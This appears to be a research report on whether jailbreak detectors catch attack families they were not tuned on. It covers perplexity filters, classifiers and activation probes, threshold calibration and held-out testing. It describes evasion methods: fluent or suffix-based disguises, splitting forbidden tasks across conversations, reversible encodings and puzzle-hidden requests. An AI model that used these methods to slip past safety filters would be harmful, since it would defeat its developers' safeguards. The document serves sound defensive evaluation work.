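# Whether jailbreak detectors work against attacks they were not tuned on

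## What jailbreak detectors do and what it means for one to generalise

Large language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to continue or answer what a user writes. Their developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. People write some jailbreaks by hand, through trial and error, and programs generate others by trying strings of text until the model complies. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, in which the user works against the developer, from prompt injections, in which an outsider works against the user, for example to steal private data.

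A jailbreak detector, also called a filter, guardrail or safety classifier, is a separate component that labels an input, an output or a whole exchange as safe or unsafe and blocks whatever it labels unsafe. Unlike refusal training, it doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers that determine what the model writes), so a developer can retune or replace it without retraining the model. Most large developers use both. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents them as layers of one defence. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain that detectors are used because current training methods do not make refusals robust enough.

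An attacker has to get past both the detector and the model. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak guardrails, count a jailbreak as successful only if the guardrail lets the exchange through and the model still produces harmful content. A detector's miss rate is therefore not the same as the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that get past the whole system and obtain the forbidden help. Suppose an attack works on an unfiltered model in 80 of 100 attempts, and the detector flags 70 of 100. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, would multiply 0.8 by the 0.3 that escape and report 24%. This is right only if escaping the detector is unrelated to working on the model, and the two may well be related. Heavy disguise can hide a request from a filter and also degrade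 the answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that two disguising attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and 49% under the other.

### Where a detector sits

A detector placed before the model receives only the prompt. It can reject a request before the model processes it, but it has to predict what the answer would contain. A detector placed after the model also receives the answer, but has to wait for it. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) points out that the same guard can pass a prompt when given the prompt alone, yet correctly flag it when also given the response.

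Some filters examine only the output, so they can miss harmful text that looks harmless without the request that produced it. Cunningham and colleagues fixed this with an "exchange classifier". It assesses the prompt first, then keeps assessing the response as the model writes it, a batch of tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so it can stop an answer partway through.

The remaining place for a detector is inside the model, where it takes activations as its input instead of text. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model processes text. Wang and colleagues note that such a detector needs access to the model's internals. The company that runs a closed model has this access, but a customer who rents the model over the internet does not.

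### The main kinds of detector

The oldest kind in this literature is the perplexity filter. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text *x* of *t* tokens, Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, define it as

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left[-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right]$$

where the probability is the one that the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. If the model gives every token a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity is 20. Fluent prose scores low and gibberish scores high, and early automated attacks worked by appending gibberish to a harmful request. Nearly 90% of the attack strings that Alon and Kamfonas generated scored above 1,000. Harmless text can score high too, especially short phrases, program code, mathematics and languages other than English. Jain, Schwarzschild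 and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, also tried a windowed filter, which checks a prompt in chunks of ten tokens so that a long fluent passage cannot dilute a short burst of gibberish. Their filters caught practically every machine-made attack, but flagged roughly one harmless instruction in ten, a rate they called untenable for a filter that simply drops what it flags.

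To build a fine-tuned text classifier, a developer collects thousands of examples, labels them safe or unsafe according to a written policy, and trains a language model, often a small one, to reproduce the labels. The classifier runs quickly and takes little compute. As OpenAI explains, it is never given the policy itself. It learns the rule from similarities among the examples, so a change of policy means training it again.

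A developer can also prompt a language model to act as a judge, giving it the policy and the content together and asking for a verdict. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss-safeguard models specifically to reason from whatever policy a developer supplies. This makes the rules easy to change, but the reasoning takes time and computing power. In some launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total compute for this kind of safety reasoning. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate than a judge of this kind.

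An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations instead of its text. In its simplest form, it multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. It adds very little computation because the model has already produced the activations while answering. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model, compared with about 8 billion for a modest-sized separate classifier. Other detectors use activations in more elaborate ways. Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), a method from Zhang and colleagues, keeps a bank of harmless and harmful reference prompts and tracks a new prompt's position relative to them from layer to layer. It flags prompts whose path looks unlike that of a harmless prompt.

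Developers often combine these kinds in a cascade, where a detector that uses little compute screens all traffic and a more compute-intensive one checks only the doubtful cases. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built for deployment, a probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned classifier.

### From a score to a decision

Most detectors output a score, and the system treats a prompt as an attack if its score is above a chosen threshold. The threshold determines both the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the detector flags, and the true-positive rate, which is the share of attacks that it flags. An attack family is a group of jailbreaks built on the same technique. The table shows invented scores for ten harmless requests and two attack families.

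| Prompts | Scores | Flagged above 0.75 | Flagged above 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmless requests | 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.20, 0.24, 0.31, 0.38, 0.72 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 4 attacks, family A | 0.80, 0.86, 0.91, 0.95 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 4 attacks, family B | 0.47, 0.55, 0.61, 0.66 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

With the threshold at 0.75, the detector catches all of family A and none of family B, so the true-positive rate is 50%, and the false-positive rate is zero. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 raises the true-positive rate to 100% and the false-positive rate to 10%.

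Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not require choosing a threshold. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random attack above a random harmless request. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. In the table, every attack in family A outscores every harmless request, so the AUROC is 1. Each attack in family B outscores nine of the ten harmless requests, so the AUROC is 0.9, even though the stricter threshold catches none of these attacks.

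The same thing happens with real detectors. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani et al., 2026) tested MTK and several other detectors on twelve published attack families. On the model Llama-3, MTK reached an AUROC of 0.918 on one family whose prompts end in a machine-optimised suffix, but it caught 0.2% of those prompts when the threshold was set to allow about 5% false positives. Tiny changes in the threshold can also greatly change the detection rate. For the same family on Llama-2, detection rose from 11% to 100% as the measured false-positive rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%.

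Even a low false-positive rate can produce many false alarms, because harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks. At a service with a million harmless requests a day, a 5% rate means 50,000 wrongly flagged requests. Research papers commonly report results at 5%, while the deployment system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of requests in a month-long trial on live traffic. When choosing a threshold, Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. They were more lenient about false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks, where some confusion is hard to avoid.

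A false-positive rate also depends on the traffic used to measure it. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold to flag 5% of a tidy collection of instructions, MTK flagged 12% to 27% of real users' prompts, depending on the model. Setting the threshold on real prompts instead brought false alarms back to around 5%, but on Llama-3 the average share of attacks caught fell from 93% to 74%.

### Three things that "it generalises" can mean

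Every published detector generalises in some sense, because one that recognised only the exact prompts in its training data would be useless. Saying that a detector generalises can mean three different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next.

Known-family generalisation means the detector catches new prompts from a family it was built to catch. A tester checks this by setting aside some prompts from each family before training. New-family generalisation means the detector catches prompts from a family that was neither used to build it nor designed against it. To check this, the tester must set aside whole families and not adjust the detector after seeing its results on them. Adaptive robustness means the detector catches attacks designed against it.

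The first two kinds of test use static attacks, which do not change in response to the system under test. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against a particular defence. The threat model specifies what the attacker knows about the defence, what they can observe of it, and what resources they have for breaking it. An automated attack is not necessarily adaptive. Nasr and colleagues criticise evaluations that run a general-purpose attack algorithm from earlier work without changing it for the defence being tested, because such a test shows little about an attacker who has studied that defence.

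Attack family is the right unit for the first two claims because detectors respond to the technique as well as to the request. Tehabsim and colleagues took 850 different harmful requests and attached machine-optimised suffixes from an existing attack. On Llama-3, MTK caught 0.7% of these prompts, but 97% of the same requests without the suffixes. The boundaries between families are partly a matter of convention, though. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) studies how to recognise from a run of attack prompts that a new method has appeared. It treats each pairing of a method and a target model as a separate source, so an old technique aimed at another model counts as new.

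One of the three claims can hold for a perplexity filter while another fails. Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on perplexity and prompt length, and it caught 355 of 359 new machine-made attacks, which is close to perfect known-family generalisation. It caught none of 23 jailbreaks written by people. The data they split into training and test sets included human-written jailbreaks, so a lack of examples does not fully explain the failure. Those prompts are fluent, and neither perplexity nor length distinguishes them from ordinary text. Jain and colleagues tested adaptive robustness by adding low perplexity to the attack algorithm's objective. The resulting attacks nearly always passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one, and the attack became much less effective against the model. The windowed filter therefore held up fairly well against a 2023 algorithm designed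 to evade it, but a person writing normal sentences would have passed it without trying to evade it.

Success on one new family does not guarantee success on another either. The main probe of Kramár and colleagues missed 8.6% of plainly worded harmful requests, a type included in its training data. On two sets of jailbreaks absent from that data, it missed 2.4% of prompts built with publicly known techniques and 42.5% of prompts in which another model had worked the request into a story. They call the story set "adaptive red teaming" (red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses), but the model that wrote the stories got no feedback from the probe. The 42.5% therefore measures new-family generalisation as this report uses the term, and an attacker who could observe the probe's decisions might do better.

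A good result against an adaptive attack may not carry over to static ones. Zhang and colleagues report that MTK caught 85% of attacks optimised against it on the model Vicuna. On the same model, Tehabsim and colleagues found that it caught 2.6% of prompts from the published suffix family, which nobody had optimised against MTK. Part of the gap probably comes from the thresholds, which Zhang and colleagues set on curated instructions and Tehabsim and colleagues on real users' prompts. But an adaptive test includes only the attacks that one attacker thought of, and the 85% is MTK's detection rate on those.

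## Why a detector trained on known attacks may miss others

A detector can miss whole families of attacks partly because developers train it to separate known attacks from harmless requests. The features that separate them often belong to the disguise, meaning the wording or formatting that gets a request past the model's refusals, rather than to the harmful request inside it. An attacker may then evade the detector by changing the disguise and keeping the request. The developer can lower the detector's threshold until it flags the new disguise, but it will then block more harmless requests.

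### What training picks up

Suppose a developer trains a detector on 1,000 attacks from one family, nearly all ending in unreadable text, and 1,000 harmless requests, including dangerous-sounding questions from chemistry students and security staff. The table gives invented results for two rules the detector could learn, both on this training data and on 1,000 attacks from a new family that uses ordinary prose.

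| Rule | Known attacks caught | Harmless requests flagged | Errors in training | New attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag unreadable text | 990 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Flag requests that sound dangerous | 900 | 100 | 200 | 900 |

Training minimises errors, so the detector learns the rule about unreadable text. Flagging a prompt when either rule applies would catch nearly every known attack but make about 100 errors, almost all on harmless requests. Once the new family of attacks appears, the developer could switch to the rule about dangerous-sounding requests, but that rule would block one harmless request in ten.

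*An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) found a similar problem in a very simple detector, a classifier that scores a model's answers by word frequency. The classifier tended to treat instructional phrasing as a sign of a successful jailbreak, and refusals or academic-sounding explanations as signs of safety. One heavily weighted feature, "url_0", was apparently left over from preparing the dataset. Style was a poor guide to harm. Only three of 16 successful jailbreak outputs from one model contained a stock instructional phrase such as "start by", though this is a small sample. A fine-tuned language model can represent far more of a text's meaning than a word count can, but whether it relies on that meaning still depends on whether the training examples require it.

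*DoubtProbe* (2026) raises the same worry about larger classifiers, including the published guard models WildGuard and ShieldGemma. It argues that attacks vary so much with the target and the optimisation method that no curated collection is likely to include every form. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but tests that hold out whole attack families have found large gaps in detection.

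A detector that reads a model's activations instead of text can still miss a harmful request after its wording changes. MTK missed nearly all the requests it had caught in plain wording once a machine-made suffix was added, so the suffix must have shifted the activations MTK uses as well as the text. Reading activations might still help, since Tehabsim and colleagues suggest that a model's internal signals may carry the malicious intent even after the wording changes.

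### The perplexity filters of 2023

The perplexity filters of 2023 are a clear example, because each relied on one known feature. Jain and colleagues set their threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a standard list of plainly worded harmful requests, so the filter passed every request on the list and responded only to the suffix. This is reasonable if the model itself refuses plain requests and every disguise that defeats the refusal looks like gibberish, but in 2023 some disguises that worked already did not look like gibberish.

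Alon and Kamfonas had evidence of this in their data. All the machine-made prompts they counted as real attacks had a perplexity above 200, and the best single threshold was close to 1,000. That threshold missed their human-written jailbreaks, and lowering it enough to catch them would also have flagged ordinary prose.

Adding prompt length as a second feature removed the false alarms, because harmless prompts with very high perplexity tend to be short, while a harmful request plus a suffix is long. But length, like perplexity, is a property of the suffix, so adding it did not help detect the human-written attacks.

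In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested a windowed perplexity filter on 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, most of them from public sources. Across six models and five thresholds, it flagged none of 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks. The attacks' perplexity was no higher than that of harmless text, so a threshold that caught them would also discard most ordinary traffic. All 3,000 records come from the same 100 prompts, so the test covered a narrower range of attacks than the total suggests, but nobody had tuned those prompts against the filter.

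Pratap and colleagues also tested Erase-and-Check, a defence with a mathematical guarantee. It deletes progressively more text from the end of a prompt and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. If the attacker has appended a suffix no longer than the maximum deletion, one of those versions is the harmful request alone, so the defence catches such attacks at least as often as the filter catches harmful requests without a suffix. The guarantee covers only this kind of attack. Jailbreaks using the fluent prompts succeeded 13.2% of the time whether the defence deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, and 13.3% of the time with no defence.

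Machine-made attacks have also become fluent. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) observes that attacks must now be fluent to pass perplexity filters, and that many newer methods enforce this. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) therefore track how uncertain the model is about each next token instead. They flag a sustained rise, which often begins where a machine-made suffix begins. On Llama-2-7B, their method reached an AUROC of 0.88 at separating attacks from harmless prompts chosen to have the same perplexity.

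The result is good evidence that the method generalises to new prompts from known attack families, since it was tuned and tested on prompts from the same five suffix families. It is weak evidence of how well the method detects attacks without a suffix, because a role-play prompt written by a person may contain no point at which the model's uncertainty starts to rise.

### The attacker chooses last

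A developer has to set a detector's features and threshold before the next attack exists. The attacker can choose a disguise afterwards, which is what the title of Nasr and colleagues' paper, "The Attacker Moves Second," refers to. The developer also has to stop every disguise, because the attacker needs only one that works.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* why this problem is worse for language models than for image classifiers, which were the subject of much of the earlier research on such attacks. Image researchers usually let the attacker change a picture only by a small, fixed amount, so defenders had a defined set of attacks to cover. Language model researchers almost always let the attacker submit any text, so defenders have no comparable set. Rando and colleagues also report that people were finding stronger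 attacks by hand than programs could, so defenders had no reliable way to search automatically for the strongest attack.

An attacker who knows the defence may need only a small change to get past it. Jain and colleagues varied the length of the suffix in their low-perplexity attack. At the best length, the attack passed the windowed filter 32% of the time, up from 17% at the original length, and its success rate against the model rose from 32% to 52%.

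Because attackers choose their inputs, a low average error rate gives little reassurance. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, write the expected loss from one use of a model as

$$\text{expected loss} \ge \alpha\,\sigma\,\lambda$$

where α is the probability that the user is an attacker, σ is the probability that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the filter, and λ is the smallest loss that such an output causes. Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker and attackers succeed 20% of the time. A service with a million requests a day would let through 20 successful attacks a day, yet these would make up only 0.002% of its traffic. If attackers then found a disguise that always worked, the daily number would rise to 100, and the detector's accuracy on ordinary requests would not change at all.

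### Detection is not an easy way around robustness

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) studies adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. It proves that a good method for detecting and rejecting these images yields a method for labeling them correctly. Many researchers had assumed that detection was easier.

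Take a detector that handles 90% of images robustly. For each of these, it labels the original correctly, and it either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within a distance ε. From this detector, one can construct a classifier that never rejects anything and is right on at least the same 90% for alterations up to ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the altered image. If it accepts the image, use its label.
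2. If it rejects the image, search everything within ε/2 for an image that it does accept, and use the label of that one.

The search always finds an image, because the detector accepts the unaltered original, which lies within ε/2 of the input. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and the detector never gives a wrong label within that distance.

The search would take impossibly long on a real neural network, so the classifier has no practical use. But it needs no additional training data, and Tramèr points to evidence that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. The theorem can therefore be used to check whether a detector's claimed results are plausible. Of 14 published detectors, the results claimed for 12 implied a classifier far better than any then known. One detector's claimed accuracy of 75% at a distance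 of 2.9 implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, where the best real one reached 30%. Most of these claims were based on tests with fixed attacks. Carlini and Wagner had already bypassed ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) and concluded that the properties people thought were intrinsic to adversarial images were not intrinsic.

The theorem does not rule out robust detection. It also does not apply directly to jailbreaks, because it requires a measure of distance between inputs and assumes that the correct label stays the same within a given distance. A jailbreaker can rewrite the entire prompt, and changing one word can make a harmful request harmless. The plausibility check therefore applies to jailbreaks only informally. Developers have not managed to train models that refuse reliably under attack, so a claim that a small add-on catches nearly everything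 needs unusually strong evidence.

### Judging meaning from text

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) ask whether any filter can reliably judge what a text means or does. They begin with computer programs. Under Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour belongs to a given category, unless the category includes all programs or none. So no filter can correctly sort every possible program into harmful and harmless. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem strictly concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory, and that real inputs and outputs have a maximum length.

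Amer and colleagues show that if a model can produce any finite text, a filter that never blocks permitted text or passes forbidden text exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which texts the policy forbids. Where no such algorithm exists, every filter is wrong about infinitely many texts. But a model with a length limit has only finitely many possible outputs, so an error-free filter exists in principle, even if only as an enormous list. Nobody has a general method for constructing this filter, and building it could require far too many resources.

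The theorem also doesn't imply a minimum average error. For any fixed pattern of use and any percentage above zero, some filter blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks less than that percentage of permitted ones. Even an undecidable policy can be easy to apply to nearly all the texts people request.

Glukhov and colleagues give another argument, which still holds under the length limit. Suppose a user can get the model to rewrite its answer by a rule the user can reverse. If the original answer is forbidden, the rewritten one should be too, since the user can recover the original. For any permitted text, some reversible rule turns a forbidden text into it, and a filter cannot determine from the output alone whether the user has that rule. To be safe, the filter would have to forbid every permitted text as well. A filter that judges meaning from the output alone must therefore permit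 everything or nothing.

The proof assumes that the model can apply any such rule accurately, but real models make mistakes. It also assumes that the filter has no information about the rule. In practice the user normally has to explain the rule in the prompt, where an input filter or a classifier that reads the whole exchange can check for it. Glukhov and colleagues say that the proof doesn't cover either of these, and they did not consider detectors that read activations.

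Their remaining argument does apply to input filters and exchange classifiers. A user can split a forbidden task into permitted parts, ask for each in a separate conversation and combine the answers. A filter that checks one conversation at a time never receives all the parts. However, the user must already know how the parts fit together, which for some tasks is the knowledge they lack.

Spreading a request over a single conversation can also get it past a monitor, even though the monitor has access to every part. Pratap and colleagues ran 6,000 such conversations of four turns each. Their monitor flagged 12% of the conversations that ended in a successful jailbreak (306 of 2,526) and 15% of the rest. These figures probably understate what a well-built monitor could do, because they had to supply the monitor's stopping rule themselves and half of the runs used keywords to score each turn.

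### Filters with less computing power than the model

Developers usually want a prompt filter that runs much faster than the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter significantly faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist.

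A time-lock puzzle is quick to set but slow to solve, however many computers work on it at once. The standard example is to compute

$$f(n,r) = r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

where *n* is the product of two secret primes. Someone who knows the primes has a shortcut. As far as anyone knows, everyone else has to square the number *t* times in a row. In the proof, the solution to the puzzle is the key to an encrypted harmful request, and the attacker hides both the puzzle and the encrypted request in the random choices behind an ordinary-looking prompt. Ball and colleagues set *t* so that the model has time to solve the puzzle and the filter doesn't. Without the solution, the filter cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

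The proof constructs both the attack and a model that extracts the puzzle, solves it and carries out the hidden request. Ball and colleagues themselves call this behaviour contrived. The theorem rules out a fast filter that protects every possible model, but does not rule out one that protects a particular real model. Ball and colleagues argue that weaknesses that looked artificial have become practical before. They cite a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) that had seemed a theoretical edge case until it was used to steal more than $60 million in 2016.

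The theorem also assumes that the filter cannot access the model's internals. An activation probe reuses the model's own computation, so the difference in speed does not constrain it in the same way. The theorem therefore does not apply to the probe, but the probe may still miss the hidden request.

Ball and colleagues prove a similar theorem for output filters, which holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. In their setting, a hypothetical judge decides which outputs are harmful, and neither the model nor the filter can consult it. They concede that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise. The theorem matters for cases such as a long business plan that subtly leads a company to exclude certain groups of customers, where even a careful reader might not notice the harm.

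### How far the argument reaches

These results show that gaps exist, but an attacker still has to find one. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues built test cases where they knew some input would break the model, but the best attacks of the time failed to find it. Jain and colleagues noted the same year that an optimised attack on a language model took roughly 100,000 to a million times as much computation as one on an image classifier. Attacks have improved a great deal since then, but testers still have to measure how hard gaps are to find in each system, separately from whether they exist.

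*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) increased the number of queries that filters could make and found that some harmful output remained across several models and types of filter. But it identified harm by matching keywords, which can flag harmless text and miss harmful text. The result is therefore weak evidence that the filters had reached a real limit.

This argument is weaker for output filters, because an answer helps the attacker only if it contains the harmful content in some form. A role-play prompt and a prompt with a suffix look nothing alike, but if both ask for the same procedure, the answers should share much of their content. To evade an output filter, the attacker must also make the model disguise its answer in a way the attacker can reverse. The drop in Claude Opus 4's science accuracy under two disguising attacks suggests that this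 can make the answers much worse. But a filter that classifies outputs can still learn the wrong features, as the word-frequency classifier did when it learned instructional style.

Narrow domains help the defender as well. A developer who only has to block help with chemical weapons can describe fairly exactly what a dangerous answer would contain. Few harmless users need such an answer, so lowering the detector's threshold wrongly blocks fewer of them. The concession by Ball and colleagues about easily recognised harm is also most likely to apply here. Rando and colleagues mention the related view that jailbreaks may be conceptually simpler to stop than attacks on image classifiers, because the system has to prevent one kind of behaviour whatever the context. Cybersecurity is harder, since people who defend systems often ask for the same things as people who attack them.

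The argument also depends on the training data. In the invented example, unreadable text was a useful feature only because harmless requests almost never contained it. If the developer adds many harmless prompts with the same kind of suffix, or harmless role-play alongside harmful role-play, the disguise no longer separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. The detector then has to learn to use something else, which could be the request itself. This works only for disguises the developer has thought to include, and an unfamiliar one might still change how the detector represents the request.

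Detectors may still fail despite these advantages, which are greatest when a single answer is recognisably harmful. Attackers can pursue other tasks, such as code whose harm depends on how someone uses it, or projects that they can request in pieces. Once one person finds a disguise that works, others can copy it with almost no effort.

The defender's best reply is that an imperfect filter is good enough if the disguises that get past it either ruin the answer or take more effort to find than the attacker can put in. None of the three theoretical results rules this out for a real model. The two sides disagree mainly about how often attackers can find a disguise that evades the filter and leaves the answer useful, which has to be tested on actual systems.

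## Testing a detector on attack families it was not trained on

A tester can estimate how often a detector will miss new disguises by treating some published attack families as if they were new. The procedure has five steps:

1. Keep whole attack families out of the detector's training data, instead of a random sample of prompts from every family.
2. Set the threshold on harmless prompts from real users, ideally users of the service that the detector will protect.
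3. Fix the false-positive rate in advance, and check it on harmless prompts that played no part in setting the threshold.
4. Report the true-positive rate for each held-out family at that threshold.
5. Rebuild the detector with different training or reference data and repeat the test.

### Holding out whole families

A random split puts prompts from every attack family in both the training data and the test data. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), which tests detectors for attacks on AI agents, reports the score from a random split as a ceiling. For the score that matters in deployment, it holds out one of seven attack families at a time. It also holds out harmless sessions from the same machines as those attacks, so a detector cannot gain from having learned what is normal on those machines.

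*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested activation probes on 18 datasets of harmless prompts, harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the datasets were either entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could score well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, and 0.912 when Fomin held each dataset out of training in turn. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

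A simple classifier could identify the dataset from the same activations with 89% accuracy, but Fomin does not claim that this causes the gap. Removing 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets barely changed the AUROC, and the best of seven standard remedies improved held-out results by only 0.7 points.

Holding out a dataset does not hold out an attack family if the training data contains the same technique. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) holds out harmful goals and reports only a small loss in most cases, but this is an easier test, because the detector may have already trained on the technique used to hide a new goal.

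*Reflex-Guard* (2026) shows two other ways an attack family can fail to be new. Its detector caught all 100 encoded prompts in a test of unfamiliar attacks, but the system already included a step for decoding them. At its default threshold, the detector caught none of 60 prompts from another family. At a much lower threshold, it caught all 60 and flagged none of 2,000 harmless prompts. If a developer adopts the lower threshold because of those 60 prompts, that family no longer counts as new, and the next test needs a different family.

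One detector achieved near-perfect results on a narrower task. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes AdvGuard, which detects attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. When each of four attack families was left out of training in turn, AdvGuard caught an average of 99.98% of the left-out attacks and flagged no harmless prompts. Attacks in all four families have the same goal, which may give the detector something to recognise however they are worded.

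Four families is also a small sample. Even if future families were drawn at random from the same source, a detector that caught all four could still miss up to 53% of future families, at 95% confidence. If it caught twelve out of twelve, it could still miss up to 22%. Testing more prompts from the same families does not lower these upper bounds.

### Setting the threshold

To set a threshold for a target false-positive rate α, the tester scores a set of harmless prompts and finds the score that a share α of them exceed. Tehabsim and colleagues write this as

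$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{s(x) : x \in C\}\big)$$

where *s(x)* is the detector's score for prompt *x*, *C* is the set of harmless prompts, and *Q* is the value below which a share 1 − α of the scores fall. With 200 prompts, a 5% rate leaves ten scores above the threshold and a 1% rate leaves two. A couple of unusual prompts can then move the threshold a long way, so a tester who wants a 1% rate needs far more than 200.

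*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of prompt-injection detectors, sets its 1% threshold on the same harmless data it uses for evaluation. It notes that this favours the detectors, because anyone deploying one has to choose the threshold in advance. *Gate AI* (2026) applies one threshold to every dataset, then calculates the threshold each dataset would have needed for the same false-positive rate. If these thresholds differ widely, a single threshold will produce too many false alarms on some kinds of traffic. Harmless prompts that resemble attacks should be tested separately. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) includes a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injections.

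Comparisons between detectors mean little unless their false-positive rates match. In cross-dataset tests, the method in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) had a lower average false-positive rate than an older classifier (32.6% versus 47.3%) but a higher average miss rate (26.1% versus 16.7%). Its AUROC was only 0.0055 higher, so raising the older classifier's threshold might have had much the same effect. One probe that Kramár and colleagues tried missed 3.9% of the jailbreaks written as stories, compared with 42.5% for the probe they chose, but it also flagged 44% of very long harmless prompts.

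Even at a 1% false alarm rate, most flagged requests can be harmless, because harmless requests far outnumber attacks. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. At 1%, the detector flags about 10,000 harmless requests. Suppose it also catches 42 of the attacks, which is about the best average that Tehabsim and colleagues found at this setting for any detector that reads a model's internals. Only about one in 240 flagged requests is an attack. At 5%, the same detector would catch 68 attacks, but it would raise more than 1,500 extra false alarms for each of the 26 extra attacks caught. *Gate AI* uses a 1% limit because people who get more false alarms than that reportedly start to ignore or bypass the detector.

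### Twelve families and five detectors

In November 2026, Tehabsim and colleagues published a test of this kind on four detectors that read a model's internals: MTK, GradSafe, HiddenDetect and a linear probe. They used a windowed perplexity filter as a baseline. GradSafe compares a prompt's gradients, which show how the model's weights would have to change to make a given answer more likely, with those of known safe and unsafe prompts. HiddenDetect measures how closely the model's activations match a pattern associated with refusing.

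They ran all five on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. The twelve attack families included machine-optimised suffixes, translation into Zulu, evolved templates, requests split into parts, persuasive rewriting and jailbreaks collected from internet users. MTK and the probe were trained only on plain harmful requests and harmless prompts, so their training data included none of the twelve families.

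Tehabsim and colleagues set detection thresholds to give a 5% false-positive rate on 200 curated instructions from the Dolly collection. At those thresholds, MTK flagged between 11.6% (on Llama-3) and 27.2% (on Mistral) of the harmless prompts in ToxicChat, which come from real users. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could plausibly explain a rate of up to about 9%. GradSafe, the probe and the perplexity filter also exceeded 5% on every model. On WildChat, a second collection of real prompts, 19 of the 20 pairings of detector and model exceeded 5%.

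The kind of prompt used to set MTK's threshold mattered more than the number of prompts. A threshold set on an equally small sample from ToxicChat produced fewer false alarms than the one set on Dolly. MTK uses other Dolly prompts as harmless references, which may help explain why Dolly prompts receive unusually low scores.

Setting the thresholds on ToxicChat brought MTK's false-positive rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%. The table shows the share of attacks that MTK then caught in six of the twelve families, and its average across all twelve.

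| Attack family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA (optimised suffix) | 11.4% | 0.2% | 100% | 2.6% |
| nanoGCG (optimised suffix) | 42.9% | 95.2% | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Zulu (translation) | 3.4% | 75.2% | 68.8% | 10.8% |
| AutoDAN (evolved templates) | 93.6% | 95.6% | 10.8% | 74.4% |
| DrAttack (split requests) | 58.4% | 86.2% | 12.4% | 78.8% |
| PAIR (rewriting by another model) | 76.8% | 82.8% | 90.6% | 72.6% |
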